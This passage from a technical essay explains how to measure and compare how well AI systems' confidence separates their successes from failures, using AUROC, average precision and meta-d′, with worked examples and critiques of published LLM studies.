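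In practice, success rates often differ because the tasks differ, and then the confidences differ too. Suppose an AI knows its exact chance of success on every task. If those chances are spread evenly between 40% and 60%, Stern's formula gives an AUROC of 0.57. If they are spread evenly between 80% and 100%, it gives 0.69. Both ranges are 20 points wide, but on the easier tasks the risk of failure runs from 0 to 20%, so the failures come mostly from tasks near 80% and are easier to tell apart from the successes.

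### The rarer outcome sets the limit

For an AUROC of 0.70, the Hanley–McNeil approximation gives a standard error of 0.077 with 90 successes and 10 failures, and 0.052 with 50 of each. The uneven set of 100 tasks therefore estimates AUROC about as precisely as an evenly split set of 46.

If we call failure the positive class instead, the same approximation gives 0.096. The true error doesn't depend on which class we call positive, but the approximation does, because it assumes exponential distributions in which the positive class has more widely spread scores. The lower figure therefore suits an AI whose failures have similar confidences, and the higher one suits an AI whose confidence varies widely across its failures. The DeLong method gives the same answer whichever class we call positive.

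The table shows what happens when we add successes or failures, for an AUROC of 0.70.

| Successes | Failures | Standard error, success positive | Standard error, failure positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.119 | 0.119 |
| 90 | 10 | 0.077 | 0.096 |
| 990 | 10 | 0.070 | 0.093 |
| Unlimited | 10 | 0.070 | 0.093 |
| 90 | 20 | 0.059 | 0.070 |

Starting from 90 successes and 10 failures, adding 10 failures improves the AUROC estimate more than adding 900 successes. With unlimited successes, we would know exactly what share of them received higher confidence than each failure, but AUROC would still be an average over only ten failures. When an AI fails at almost everything, the small number of successes limits the estimate in the same way.

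Baker, Bosch and colleagues (2024), in *On Fixing the Right Problems in Predictive Analytics*, respond to critics who fault AUROC for these wide confidence intervals. They agree that the intervals widen but don't see this as a flaw, partly because we can calculate how much they widen. I think this defence is fair, because we can't learn much from ten failures about how an AI behaves when it fails, whatever measure we use. But they are wrong that accuracy has no formula for its confidence interval, since the Wilson interval is one.

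### A ranking based on four errors and six

A medical study shows how easily a few errors can produce an apparent ranking. Nazzal (2026), in *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, gave five GPT models short descriptions of invented patients and asked them to choose between Alzheimer-type decline and cognitive problems caused by depression, and to state their confidence from 0 to 100. Thirty-six descriptions had a right answer, and each was presented with three versions of the prompt, giving 108 trials per model.

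The error counts below are calculated from the reported accuracies. The standard errors are Hanley–McNeil approximations, given as ranges because they depend on which class is treated as positive.

| Model | Errors in 108 trials | AUROC | Approximate standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.5 | 0 | Undefined | |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 4 | 0.786 | 0.09 to 0.14 |
| gpt-5 | 6 | 0.919 | 0.04 to 0.08 |
| gpt-4.1-nano | 6 | 0.873 | 0.05 to 0.09 |
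| gpt-5-nano | 31 | 0.644 | 0.06 |

gpt-5 looks much better than gpt-4.1-mini, with an AUROC 0.133 higher. But if we treat the two results as independent, the difference has a standard error between 0.10 and 0.16. Even the narrower 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.06 to 0.33, so the data don't establish which model is better at recognising its errors.

If gpt-5 had failed one more trial, with higher confidence than on any of its successes, its AUROC would have dropped from 0.919 to 0.79, almost exactly gpt-4.1-mini's score.

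These standard errors are also too small, because they treat the 108 trials as independent. A model that misreads one description may well do so under all three prompts, so six errors could come from two descriptions. In the main run of gpt-4.1-nano, which had one more error than the comparison run in the table and an AUROC of 0.876, all seven errors came from two kinds of case, both with moderate evidence of Alzheimer-type decline. Each kind had three descriptions, so the seven errors came from three to five of them. Nazzal allowed for the repeated descriptions in the regressions but gave no confidence interval for AUROC.

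gpt-5-nano does seem to be worse than gpt-5, since the gap of 0.275 is about three to four standard errors, although the repeats weaken that evidence too. Nazzal draws the cautious conclusion that newer or stronger models don't necessarily have better discrimination. With so few errors, the study can't show whether they do.

AUROC is undefined for gpt-5.5 because all its answers were right. Its mean confidence was 78.6%, so it was underconfident by about 21 percentage points. Its confidence may still have been informative, since it varied with the strength and completeness of the evidence, but we can't tell whether it would have been lower on a wrong answer.

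### Are five successes and five failures enough?

Some studies report AUROC only if a model has a minimum number of both correct and incorrect answers. Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues (2026), in *Decision and System One Models in Rheumatology*, require at least five of each. They tested models on 172 questions from Spanish medical exams, in Spanish and in English, and on 52 diagnostic cases where the right diagnosis was among the options.

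The rule excluded the two strongest models on the exam questions. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna made four errors in each language, and GPT-6 Sol made one. The table shows these models and some results that met the rule, with the study's bootstrap confidence intervals.

| Model | Test | Count of rarer outcome | AUROC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | Exam, both languages | 1 error | Not reported | |
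| GPT-6 Luna | Exam, both languages | 4 errors | Not reported | |
| Laya | Diagnostic cases | 5 correct | 0.323 | 0.031 to 0.729 |
| Clef | Exam, English | 12 errors | 0.789 | 0.641 to 0.915 |
| Jev | Exam, Spanish | 12 errors | 0.904 | 0.843 to 0.956 |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | Exam, English | 24 errors | 0.933 | 0.891 to 0.966 |

Leaving out GPT-6 Sol was the right decision. It gave only two answers a probability below 90%, and one of them was its only error, so at least 170 of its 171 correct answers had higher confidence than the error. Its AUROC would have been at least 0.99, the best in the study, based on one error. That answer may not even be a real error. The question asked for the most effective way to prevent hip fractures, and the official answer from 2011–2012 was physical activity. GPT-6 Sol and several other models chose bisphosphonates, which are bone-strengthening drugs. Madrid-García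 and colleagues suggest that the official answer may no longer reflect current practice. A mistake in the answer key can determine the AUROC of a model with only one error, though it would have little effect if the model had made 50.

Laya passed the rule with exactly five correct answers. Its AUROC of 0.323 suggests that the model was more confident when it was wrong, but the interval covers most of the possible range, including values well above 0.5. Five correct answers out of 52 is also what random guessing would produce on these cases. If they were lucky guesses, the model's confidence scores would have had no basis for separating them from the wrong answers.

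Five failures are too few for a useful estimate. With five failures, 167 successes and an AUROC of 0.70, the standard error formula gives a value between 0.10 and 0.13, so the 95% confidence interval is at best 0.50 to 0.90. Adding more successes would hardly narrow the interval.

A better minimum depends on how precise the estimate needs to be. To estimate an AUROC of 0.70 with a 95% confidence interval of ±0.10, we need at least 19 to 34 cases of the rarer outcome, even with unlimited cases of the other. For ±0.05, we need 75 to 133. Five successes and five failures can serve as the minimum for reporting an AUROC at all, but an AUROC that barely meets it shouldn't affect a ranking.

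### What an alarm is worth

Even a precisely measured AUROC isn't enough to predict how often an alarm will be right. Suppose a team sets an alarm to go off whenever the AI's confidence falls below a threshold. The alarm catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 20% of successes. If we treat the alarm as a confidence score with two values, its AUROC is 0.80 regardless of how many tasks fail. The table shows what the team would see in 1,000 tasks.

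| Share of tasks that fail | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 | 100 | 80% |
| 20% | 160 | 160 | 50% |
| 5% | 40 | 190 | 17% |
| 1% | 8 | 198 | 4% |

When 5% of tasks fail, there are so many successes that 20% of them outnumber all the failures. In general, if *f* is the share of tasks that fail, *c* is the share of failures the alarm catches and *w* is the share of successes it wrongly flags, then:

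Share of alarms that are right = *f* × *c* / (*f* × *c* + (1 − *f*) × *w*)

*Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) includes a similar calculation, in which the share of alarms that are correct drops from 88.9% to 0.8% as the share of true cases drops from 50% to 0.1%.

This is easy to forget when moving an alarm from a test to real use. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) describes a detector that was right in 95.5% of its alarms, averaged over two datasets where at least 82% of cases were real. On a third dataset, where 10.5% were real, only 18.3% of its alarms were right. The formula above predicted 17.7%. A team that tests an alarm on a benchmark where half the tasks fail should therefore recalculate how often its alarms will be right at the failure rate it expects in use.

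An alarm that is usually wrong can still be useful. When 5% of tasks fail, the alarm in the table flags 230 tasks out of 1,000, and these contain 40 of the 50 failures. A reviewer finds a failure in about one of every six flagged tasks, compared with one in 20 tasks chosen at random. Only 1.3% of the unflagged tasks are failures. If reviews are quick and missed failures do serious damage, this is a good alarm. But if the team automatically threw away all flagged work, it would lose 190 good results to stop 40 bad ones.

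The same arithmetic applies in reverse when the AI fails at almost everything. If it succeeds at only 5% of tasks, and is highly confident in 80% of its successes and 20% of its failures, then only 17% of its high-confidence results are right.

### Should AUPRC replace AUROC?

Many researchers switch to the area under the precision-recall curve, or AUPRC, because of this problem. *Precision* is the share of alarms that are right, and *recall* is the share of failures that trigger an alarm. The curve plots one against the other as the threshold moves. Researchers often estimate the area with *average precision*, the mean of the precision values at the thresholds where each failure first triggers an alarm.

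In the ten-task example, the failures have confidences of 40, 60, 75 and 90. If we flag every task with confidence at or below 40, we flag one task, and it is a failure. At 60, two of the three flagged tasks are failures, at 75 three of five, and at 90 four of nine. The average of these shares (1, 0.667, 0.6 and 0.444) is 0.678.

Average precision depends on which outcome counts as positive. If we look for successes instead, starting with the tasks where the AI is most confident, it is 0.780. AUROC is 0.729 in both cases, provided we reverse the confidences along with the labels. Readers therefore can't interpret an AUPRC unless the researchers report which class they treated as positive.

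The chance level of AUPRC also depends on how often the AI fails. If confidences are unrelated to success, the share of failures among flagged tasks is about the same at every threshold, so AUPRC is close to the share of failures in the whole set. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) shows that the precision-recall curve always ends at this share, because the loosest threshold flags every task. For an AI that fails 5% of its tasks, useless confidences score about 0.05 if failure is the positive class and 0.95 if success is, so an AUPRC of 0.96 could be barely above chance.

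Baygin and colleagues note that the chance level of average precision is slightly higher than the failure rate in finite sets. In small sets the difference is large. With 5 failures in 100 tasks, random confidences without ties score 0.09 on average, compared with a failure rate of 0.05. With 4 failures in 10 tasks, they score 0.53, compared with 0.40, which makes the example's 0.678 less impressive.

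AUROC was the same in both groups from *Model validation in machine learning*, but average precision was 0.918 in the group where half the cases were positive and 0.463 in the group where 5% were. The lower value doesn't mean the ranking was worse, because the chance level was also lower, at 0.05 instead of 0.50. An average precision of 0.463 is about nine times chance in the second group, while 0.918 is less than twice chance in the first.

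#### The case for AUPRC

*Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues, 2022), a guide to evaluating image analysis from a consortium of 73 experts, recommends AUROC as the default. But it says average precision may be more suitable when one class is rare and matters most, because AUROC ignores what share of alarms are false and can give an overly optimistic impression. In one of its examples, a test finds 10 of 11 diseased patients and wrongly flags 100 of 10,100 healthy ones. The average of its accuracy on diseased patients and its accuracy on healthy ones, which is the AUROC of a yes-or-no signal, is 0.95. Yet only 9% of its alarms are right, so in cancer screening more than 90% of the resulting biopsies would be unnecessary.

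AUROC also counts thresholds that nobody would use. *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (Brabec and Machlica, 2018) gives the example of network intrusion detection, where analysts can't tolerate a false positive rate above 0.01%. The other 99.99% of the ROC curve's horizontal axis is irrelevant to them, but it contributes almost all of the area under the curve. As with Systems C and D, the system with the higher AUROC can be the worse choice.

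For similar reasons, *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026) uses average precision as its main measure for detecting a rare heart condition. Screening depends on the cases at the top of the ranked list, where average precision is most sensitive. The paper still reports AUROC and notes that average precision isn't comparable between datasets with different shares of positive cases.

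#### The replies

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, argue that the choice shouldn't depend on class imbalance at all. They start from a pair of formulas. Treating failure as the positive class, we set the alarm threshold at the confidence of each failure in turn. Let F be the share of successes flagged at that threshold, S the share of all tasks flagged and *f* the share of tasks that fail. Averaging over the failures gives:

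AUROC = 1 − average of F

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − *f*) × average of (F / S)

Dividing by S gives false alarms more weight at strict thresholds, where the alarm flags few tasks. AUPRC therefore gives more weight to improvements among the tasks the AI is least confident about, while AUROC weights improvements equally anywhere in the ranking.

Unlike AUROC, average precision changes more when a failure moves near the top of the ranking than near the bottom. Suppose we rank ten tasks from the AI's least to most confident, and the two it failed are second and ninth. AUROC is 0.50 and average precision is 0.36. Moving either failure up one place raises AUROC to 0.56. Average precision rises to 0.61 if the second-place failure moves to first, but only to 0.375 if the ninth-place failure moves to eighth.

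Which behaviour is better depends on the use and can't be decided from rarity alone. McDermott and colleagues favour AUPRC when it is important to avoid false alarms and only the top of the list matters, as when a laboratory can test only a few candidate drugs. They favour AUROC when it is important to avoid missing cases, since missed cases lie further down the list, and when nobody knows yet how the system will be used.

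They also searched more than 1.5 million papers for the claim that AUPRC is better under class imbalance, and found it in 424. Of these, 167 cited no source, and another 135 cited only papers that don't make the claim. This suggests that many researchers have repeated the claim without checking it, though it doesn't show that the claim is false.

They also studied datasets that mix groups with different base rates. If one group has far fewer positive cases and the scores are calibrated for that group, the single correction that raises AUPRC most will almost certainly be in the other group. In a simulation, they gave two groups positive rates of 5% and 1%, then repeatedly picked the best of 15 random reshufflings of the scores. Choosing by AUPRC improved the ranking in the 5% group but worsened it in the 1% group, while choosing by AUROC improved both. On real datasets, where the base rates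 differed less, the effect was mixed for small differences and grew as the difference increased. On a benchmark that combines hard and easy coding tasks, AUPRC could similarly favour prompts that find failures among the hard tasks but miss the rare failures among the easy ones.

Van Calster and colleagues argue that AUROC is not misleading when one outcome is rare. In their view, it measures discrimination and was never meant to account for the harm mistakes cause, so no AUROC value can show that a model is useful, whether or not the outcomes are balanced. AUPRC tends to be lower than AUROC under imbalance because it measures something else. They object that AUPRC ignores cases correctly left unflagged and mixes discrimination with usefulness without accounting for how harmful each kind of mistake is.

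Van Calster also co-wrote *Metrics Reloaded*, which keeps AUROC as its default. Everyone in this debate accepts that AUROC can be high while most alarms are false. They disagree only about whether a second area under a curve is the right way to show this.

AUPRC usually isn't a better test of AI confidence than AUROC. A team that can review 20 patches a day wants to know how many of the failures are among the 20 patches the AI is least confident in, and it can count those directly. AUPRC emphasises the right part of the list, but it combines the result at that threshold with results at many others, and its chance level changes with the success rate. If the team doesn't know its threshold yet, AUROC and a table of alarms at several plausible failure rates are more useful. The area under the precision-recall-gain curve was designed to remove AUPRC's dependence on the base rate, but according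 to *meval* (2025), it is often ill-defined when the sample is small and very unbalanced.

### How to get more failures

The safest remedy for too few failures is to run more tasks of the same kind, which leaves the population of tasks unchanged. But this can take many tasks. If an AI fails 5% of the time, collecting 34 failures takes about 680. Repeating the same tasks is often easier but adds less information.

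Harder tasks produce failures faster, and Nazzal recommends them for models like gpt-5.5. In the rheumatology study, GPT-6 Sol made too few errors on the exams for an AUROC. It made 12 errors on the 52 diagnostic cases, where its AUROC was 0.872 (95% confidence interval 0.749 to 0.957). That estimate can't substitute for the missing exam result, because a model's confidence may separate right answers from wrong ones on one kind of question and not on another. Jev's AUROC, for instance, was 0.904 on the Spanish exam questions and 0.737 on the diagnostic cases, although the intervals overlap slightly. Harder tasks are the right choice if the AI will face such tasks in use, but not if it will mostly face easy ones.

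When task outcomes are already on record, a company can estimate AUROC more precisely from the same number of confidence ratings by sampling more of the rarer outcome. Suppose it has logs of 10,000 tasks, of which 300 failed, and can ask the AI for its confidence on only 600 of them. A random sample of 600 would include about 18 failures, and with an AUROC of 0.70 the standard error would be between 0.053 and 0.070. Taking all 300 failures and a random 300 of the successes would reduce the standard error to 0.021.

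This is valid because, as Brabec and Machlica explain, random sampling within a class leaves the ROC curve unchanged, apart from sampling error. The enriched set has a different success rate from the original population, but its AUROC estimates the same quantity. The method saves nothing if the company has to run the tasks to find out which ones fail.

The sampling must be random within each outcome. If the company collected only failures that customers complained about, it might get the ones where the AI had sounded most certain, and AUROC would be too low. If it added failures from a harder benchmark, AUROC might be too high, because the AI could spot those tasks by their difficulty alone.

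Measures that depend on the success rate need correcting after enrichment. An AI that gives 97% confidence to every task in the log is perfectly calibrated, since it completes 97% of them. In the enriched set it completes only 50%, so it would seem to be overconfident by 47 points. The hit rate of an alarm changes as well. Brabec and Machlica give a formula that corrects it, where *r* is the real failure rate and *t* is the failure rate in the test set:

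Corrected share = (*r*/*t*) × correct alarms / [(*r*/*t*) × correct alarms + ((1 − *r*)/(1 − *t*)) × false alarms]

On a set of 300 failures and 300 successes, an alarm that catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 20% of successes would produce 240 correct alarms and 60 false ones, so 80% of its alarms would be correct. With a real failure rate of 3%, only 11% of its alarms would be correct.

If none of these options is practical, researchers should leave out the AUROC. This keeps the population unchanged and avoids a number based on a handful of tasks. They can still report the success rate, the mean confidence and the confidence on each failure. For GPT-6 Sol, Madrid-García and colleagues report that 170 of the 172 exam answers in each language had a probability of at least 90%, and all 170 were right. These figures are more useful than an AUROC based on one disputed question.

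Leaving models out of a table of AUROCs distorts comparisons. The missing models are often the most accurate ones, so the highest AUROC in the table may not belong to the system that is best at recognising its failures. The table should therefore include those models, with their error counts in place of the AUROC.

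## Can the AUROCs of two AI systems be compared?

Yes, but how to compare them depends on whether both AUROCs are based on the same outcomes. Two confidence methods applied to one system's answers are tested on the same successes and failures, while two systems attempting the same tasks each have their own.

### Two confidence methods for the same answers

Suppose the AI in the ten-task example has a second source of confidence, such as token probabilities, for the same ten results:

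| | Successes | Failures | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 95, 90, 90, 80, 70, 60 | 90, 75, 60, 40 | 0.729 |
| Second method | 98, 92, 88, 85, 75, 70 | 80, 65, 50, 30 | 0.917 |

The tasks are in the same order in both rows. To test the gap of 0.188, the paired version of the DeLong method uses each task's placement, which is the share of failures a success beats, or the share of successes that beat a failure. We subtract each task's placement under stated confidence from its placement under the second method. The differences are 0, 0.125, 0.125, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.375 for the successes, and 0.333, 0.333, 0.083 and 0 for the failures. Their variances are 0.0172 and 0.0295, so the variance of the gap is:

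0.0172/6 + 0.0295/4 = 0.0102

The standard error is 0.101, and the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from −0.01 to 0.39, though ten tasks are too few to rely on the normal approximation. If we wrongly treated the two AUROCs as coming from separate sets of tasks, the standard error would be 0.205, about twice as large. Pairing reduces the standard error because the same tasks are hard to rank with both methods, so the two AUROCs share some sampling error, which cancels when we subtract one from the other.

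### Two systems with different failures

The paired DeLong test doesn't apply directly to two systems, because one can succeed at a task where the other fails. In *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (2020), Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues conclude that researchers can't directly compare different models' AUROCs for detecting their own errors, because each model has a different set of errors to detect, and one set may be easier than another. They accept the comparison when the right answers are the same for every model, such as when models must spot images unlike their training data.

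By contrast, Baker and colleagues see AUROC as useful partly because researchers can test two models against each other. But they are writing about models that predict an outcome in the world, which doesn't depend on the model.

Comparing the AUROCs of two AI systems seems reasonable for some purposes. AUROC measures how well a system's confidence separates its correct work from its errors. This is a real property of the system, and a team that adopts the system will have to deal with its errors. But a higher AUROC doesn't show that a system is better at self-assessment in general, because its errors may be easier to spot.

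We can test the difference between two systems' AUROCs with a bootstrap that resamples tasks, keeping both systems' confidences and outcomes for each task drawn. For each resample, we compute both AUROCs and subtract one from the other. The middle 95% of these differences is the 95% confidence interval.

If a few tasks look easy and both systems are wrongly confident of solving them, drawing those tasks more often lowers both AUROCs, and the difference between the AUROCs changes less than either one does. Drawing tasks separately for each system would lose this benefit.

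Two systems' confidence intervals can overlap even when the interval for the difference between their AUROCs excludes zero, so checking for overlap can't replace this step. Suppose the AUROCs are 0.70 and 0.80, each with a standard error of 0.03. Their intervals overlap, running from 0.64 to 0.76 and from 0.74 to 0.86. If the estimates are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(0.03² + 0.03²) = 0.042, which is less than the 0.06 obtained by adding the two standard errors. The interval for the difference therefore runs from 0.02 to 0.18, which excludes zero. If the estimates have a correlation of 0.5 because the systems share tasks, it narrows to between 0.04 and 0.16.

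Comparing two AUROCs takes more tasks than estimating one. If two systems have true AUROCs of 0.70 and 0.80, each succeeds at half the tasks, and their estimates are independent, a study needs about 370 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Smaller studies often can't show which system has the higher AUROC, as with the medical models that made only four and six errors.

If the interval for the difference between two systems' AUROCs includes zero, that doesn't show the systems are equally good. Researchers can decide in advance which differences are too small to matter. In *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, Servajean and Servajean (2026) used a margin of 0.05 for AUROC. They called a difference negligible only if its whole interval lay within the margin, and practically significant only if the whole interval lay outside it.

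### Why accuracy can affect AUROC

Even a precisely measured difference in AUROC may come from a difference in accuracy. Suppose two systems each answer 100 questions with two options. Both know exactly when they are guessing, and give 50% confidence when they guess and 100% when they know the answer. One knows 80 answers and guesses 20, so it gets 90 right and has an AUROC of 0.94. The other knows 20 and guesses 80, so it gets 60 right and has an AUROC of 0.67. *Measuring metacognitive performance* (Guggenmos, 2021) explains that even an ideal observer can't tell which guesses will turn out right, so AUROC falls as guessing becomes more common.

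Accuracy can also work in the opposite direction. *Which models are innately best at uncertainty estimation?* (2022) discusses a thought experiment by Ding and colleagues (2019), who take a model's least confident correct answers and make them wrong without changing the confidences. In the ten-task example, this gives:

| Successes changed to failures | Success rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 0.729 |
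| The one at 60 | 50% | 0.840 |
| Those at 60 and 70 | 40% | 0.917 |
| Those at 60, 70 and 80 | 30% | 0.952 |

The system gets worse at the tasks, but its AUROC rises because the new failures have low confidence.

*Which models are innately best at uncertainty estimation?* replies that a model's confidence would probably change if its answer did. It adds that the higher AUROC is useful because a user can now tell more reliably which answers to accept. It also reports a rank correlation of only 0.03 between accuracy and AUROC across 484 image classifiers.

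The second point is right, but accuracy could still explain the difference between two particular models. Opposite correlations within families of related classifiers can average out to nearly zero. The correlation was 0.95 among 20 vision transformers and −0.70 among 15 models of the EfficientNetV2 family.

Li and Steyvers plotted accuracy against AUROC for language models and image classifiers on several benchmarks. The two were not perfectly correlated, and AUROC varied widely among the language models. Accuracy therefore can't substitute for AUROC, but it may still affect AUROC, since an imperfect correlation can be strong.

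### The correction from psychology

Psychologists have the same problem when they compare people who differ in skill. Their standard correction comes from signal detection theory and applies to tasks with two possible answers.

Suppose an AI has to label film reviews as positive or negative. The theory assumes that each review produces a single number, the internal evidence, and that the AI answers "positive" if this number is above a threshold. The evidence follows a normal distribution for positive reviews and another, with the same spread but a lower average, for negative ones. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is *d′* ("d-prime"). It measures how well the AI can do the task itself:

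d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here the hit rate is the share of positive reviews that the AI labels positive, and the false alarm rate is the share of negative reviews that it labels positive. The function z converts a share into standard deviations. If the AI labels 84% of positive reviews and 16% of negative reviews as positive, d′ is about 1 − (−1) = 2.

An ideal observer bases its confidence on how far the evidence is from the threshold, so d′ and the position of the threshold determine its AUROC. The values in the table apply when the two labels are equally common and the observer favours neither.

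| d′ | Success rate | AUROC of an ideal observer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% | 0.58 |
| 1 | 69% | 0.66 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.80 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.90 |

*Meta-d′* reverses this calculation. It is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. In practice, a program fits meta-d′ to the whole pattern of ratings, but the table illustrates the principle. A system with a d′ of 3 and an AUROC of 0.80 has a meta-d′ of about 2, so its ratio of meta-d′ to d′ is 0.67. A system with a d′ of 1 and an AUROC of 0.66 has a ratio of 1. The second system has the lower AUROC, but its confidence ratings reflect all the evidence behind its answers.

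Fleming and Lau call this ratio metacognitive efficiency, and interpret a ratio of 0.7 as a loss of 30% of the available evidence. According to the review *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a ratio above 1 means that confidence draws on information that was not used to produce the answer. This could happen if a system detects a mistake after answering.

The ratio divides one noisy estimate by another, so it can take extreme values when d′ is small. Guggenmos examined it in a database of 6,912 people. Among those with a d′ above 0.5 and at least 400 trials, 2.4% had negative ratios and 4% had ratios above 1.5. In studies with fewer than 200 trials, the shares were 4% and 10%. The ratio also fell by about 0.08 for each extra unit of d′, so it didn't fully remove the effect of performance.

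Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested 17 measures by corrupting a few confidence ratings, lowering them on correct answers and raising them on wrong ones. With 2% of the ratings corrupted, the measures fell by an average of 0.35 times their normal fluctuation with 50 trials and 1.04 times with 400. So a small real decline is hard to detect without several hundred trials per person. Many of the measures also depended strongly on task performance. Rahnev used only two-choice tasks because most of the measures don't apply to other kinds.

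### Language models on two-choice tasks

Servajean and Servajean applied the correction to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. The models labelled 20,000 film review excerpts as positive or negative, 10,000 sentences as spoken or written, and 10,000 sentences as complete or missing a "the". They rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The film reviews needed more trials because d′ was above 3, which left few errors to analyse.

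The ratio ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90, so every model lost some of its evidence when rating its confidence. Across the nine pairings of model and task, AUROC had a rank correlation of 0.9 with d′, which means much of the variation in AUROC reflected how well the models did the tasks. For example, GPT-5 and DeepSeek had significantly different AUROCs on different tasks, but their ratios did not differ significantly.

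In one comparison, Mistral had a higher ratio but a lower AUROC on spoken and written sentences than DeepSeek had on film reviews. Servajean and Servajean present this as a warning about AUROC, but the comparison changes both the model and the task. When they compared models on the same task, AUROC mostly agreed with the ratio, even on the missing-word task, where GPT-5's d′ was more than twice that of the other models. Their results are a good reason to avoid comparing AUROCs across tasks, but a weaker reason to distrust comparisons on the same task.

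### Is the correction justified for open-ended tasks?

Most tasks for AI systems don't have two fixed answers. A coding agent writing a patch, for example, isn't deciding whether a signal is present. Researchers can still apply signal detection theory by using "correct" and "incorrect" as the two labels, but Cacioli (2026) argues in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* that this makes the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ meaningless. Both measures then come from the same table of confidence and correctness, so their ratio stays near 1 whatever the system does. Any differences in the ratio reflect whether confidence varies more among right answers or wrong ones.

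An earlier experiment shows how unstable the forced ratio can be. In *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, Cacioli (2026) gave the same 3,000 trivia questions to two versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, one with its numbers compressed to save memory and one at 16-bit precision.

| Subject | Ratio, compressed | Ratio, 16-bit | AUROC, compressed | AUROC, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
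| Arts | 0.606 | 1.542 | 0.710 | 0.680 |
| History | 0.615 | 0.470 | 0.669 | 0.672 |
| Geography | 1.210 | 0.798 | 0.629 | 0.668 |
| Science | 1.352 | 1.436 | 0.619 | 0.643 |

Arts went from the lowest ratio to the highest, while the order of the AUROCs stayed the same. In the compressed version, the ratio ranked the subjects in the reverse order of AUROC. All the d′ values were below 0.9, so small changes in d′ changed the ratio a lot. The AUROC order stayed the same partly by luck, because the top three 16-bit values are within 0.012 of each other and have standard errors of about 0.02. Still, no AUROC changed by more than 0.04, while the ratio for arts more than doubled.

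*Do LLMs Know What They Know?* replaces the ratio with a measure that needs no pair of fixed answers. It is the share of the uncertainty about correctness that confidence removes:

Information about correctness in the confidence / total uncertainty about correctness

The result is 0 if confidence is uninformative and 1 if it shows whether each answer is correct. Cacioli applied it to 224,000 answers from four small models. The replacement measure ranked the models in the same order as AUROC on both sets of questions.

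Scoring errors can distort comparisons between models of different accuracy, as they did in earlier versions of this study. Those versions reported that the less accurate a model was, the more informative its confidence. But the scoring program often marked a right answer wrong if it appeared inside a longer sentence. It missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. The table shows the results on trivia questions before and after Cacioli corrected the scoring.

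| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 42.8% | 47.8% | 0.839 | 0.847 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 42.7% | 56.0% | 0.855 | 0.792 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 54.3% | 58.4% | 0.831 | 0.833 |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 60.0% | 62.7% | 0.747 | 0.760 |

Mistral dropped from first to third. The rank correlation between accuracy and the information measure weakened from −1.00 to −0.80, and on a second set of questions it was zero. With only four models, chance alone would produce a correlation of −0.80 or lower one time in six.

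The correction also weakens a result in *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026), which used the old scoring. In that paper, making three models' word choices more random raised AUROC by 0.07 to 0.15 while accuracy fell. In the corrected data, which covered a narrower range of randomness, only Llama-3-8B-Base's confidence became clearly more informative as randomness increased.

Another measure from psychology is *type 2 d′*, which applies the d′ formula directly to confidence. The hit rate is the share of right answers with high confidence, and the false alarm rate is the share of wrong answers with high confidence. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (Park, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026) used it on trivia questions, asking each model separately whether it knew the answer. The last three columns below are calculated from the paper's reported rates, with AUROC giving half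 credit for ties.

| Model | Accuracy | Type 2 d′ | "Yes" when right | "Yes" when wrong | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 85.2% | 0.94 | 95% | 77% | 0.59 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.7% | 0.68 | 97% | 88% | 0.54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.2% | 0.95 | 84% | 52% | 0.66 |

GPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 score equally well on type 2 d′, but the AUROC of their yes-or-no answers differs by 0.07. Their type 2 d′ scores are equal because the measure assumes that confidence is normally distributed with the same spread for right and wrong answers. Fleming and Lau reject that assumption because it can't hold if the standard model of the task itself is true. Type 2 d′ also doesn't correct for accuracy.

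So the psychological correction isn't justified for open-ended tasks. It makes sense for measuring how much of its evidence a system uses on a two-choice task, provided there are thousands of trials and d′ is well above zero. For other tasks, reporting the success rate beside each AUROC is better.

Someone choosing a system usually needs the uncorrected numbers anyway. An ideal observer with a d′ of 0.5 has a perfect ratio of 1, but its AUROC is only 0.58, so its confidence is little help in finding errors. A higher AUROC isn't enough to choose a system either. When Cacioli kept only the most confident half of each model's answers, accuracy rose more for Llama-3-8B-Base than for Gemma, but Gemma's remaining answers were still more accurate, at 80.1% against 74.0%.

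### Picking the best of many

A comparison is misleading when researchers try many models or prompts and report only the best AUROC. The best score is usually due to both ability and luck, and the luck won't carry over to new tasks.

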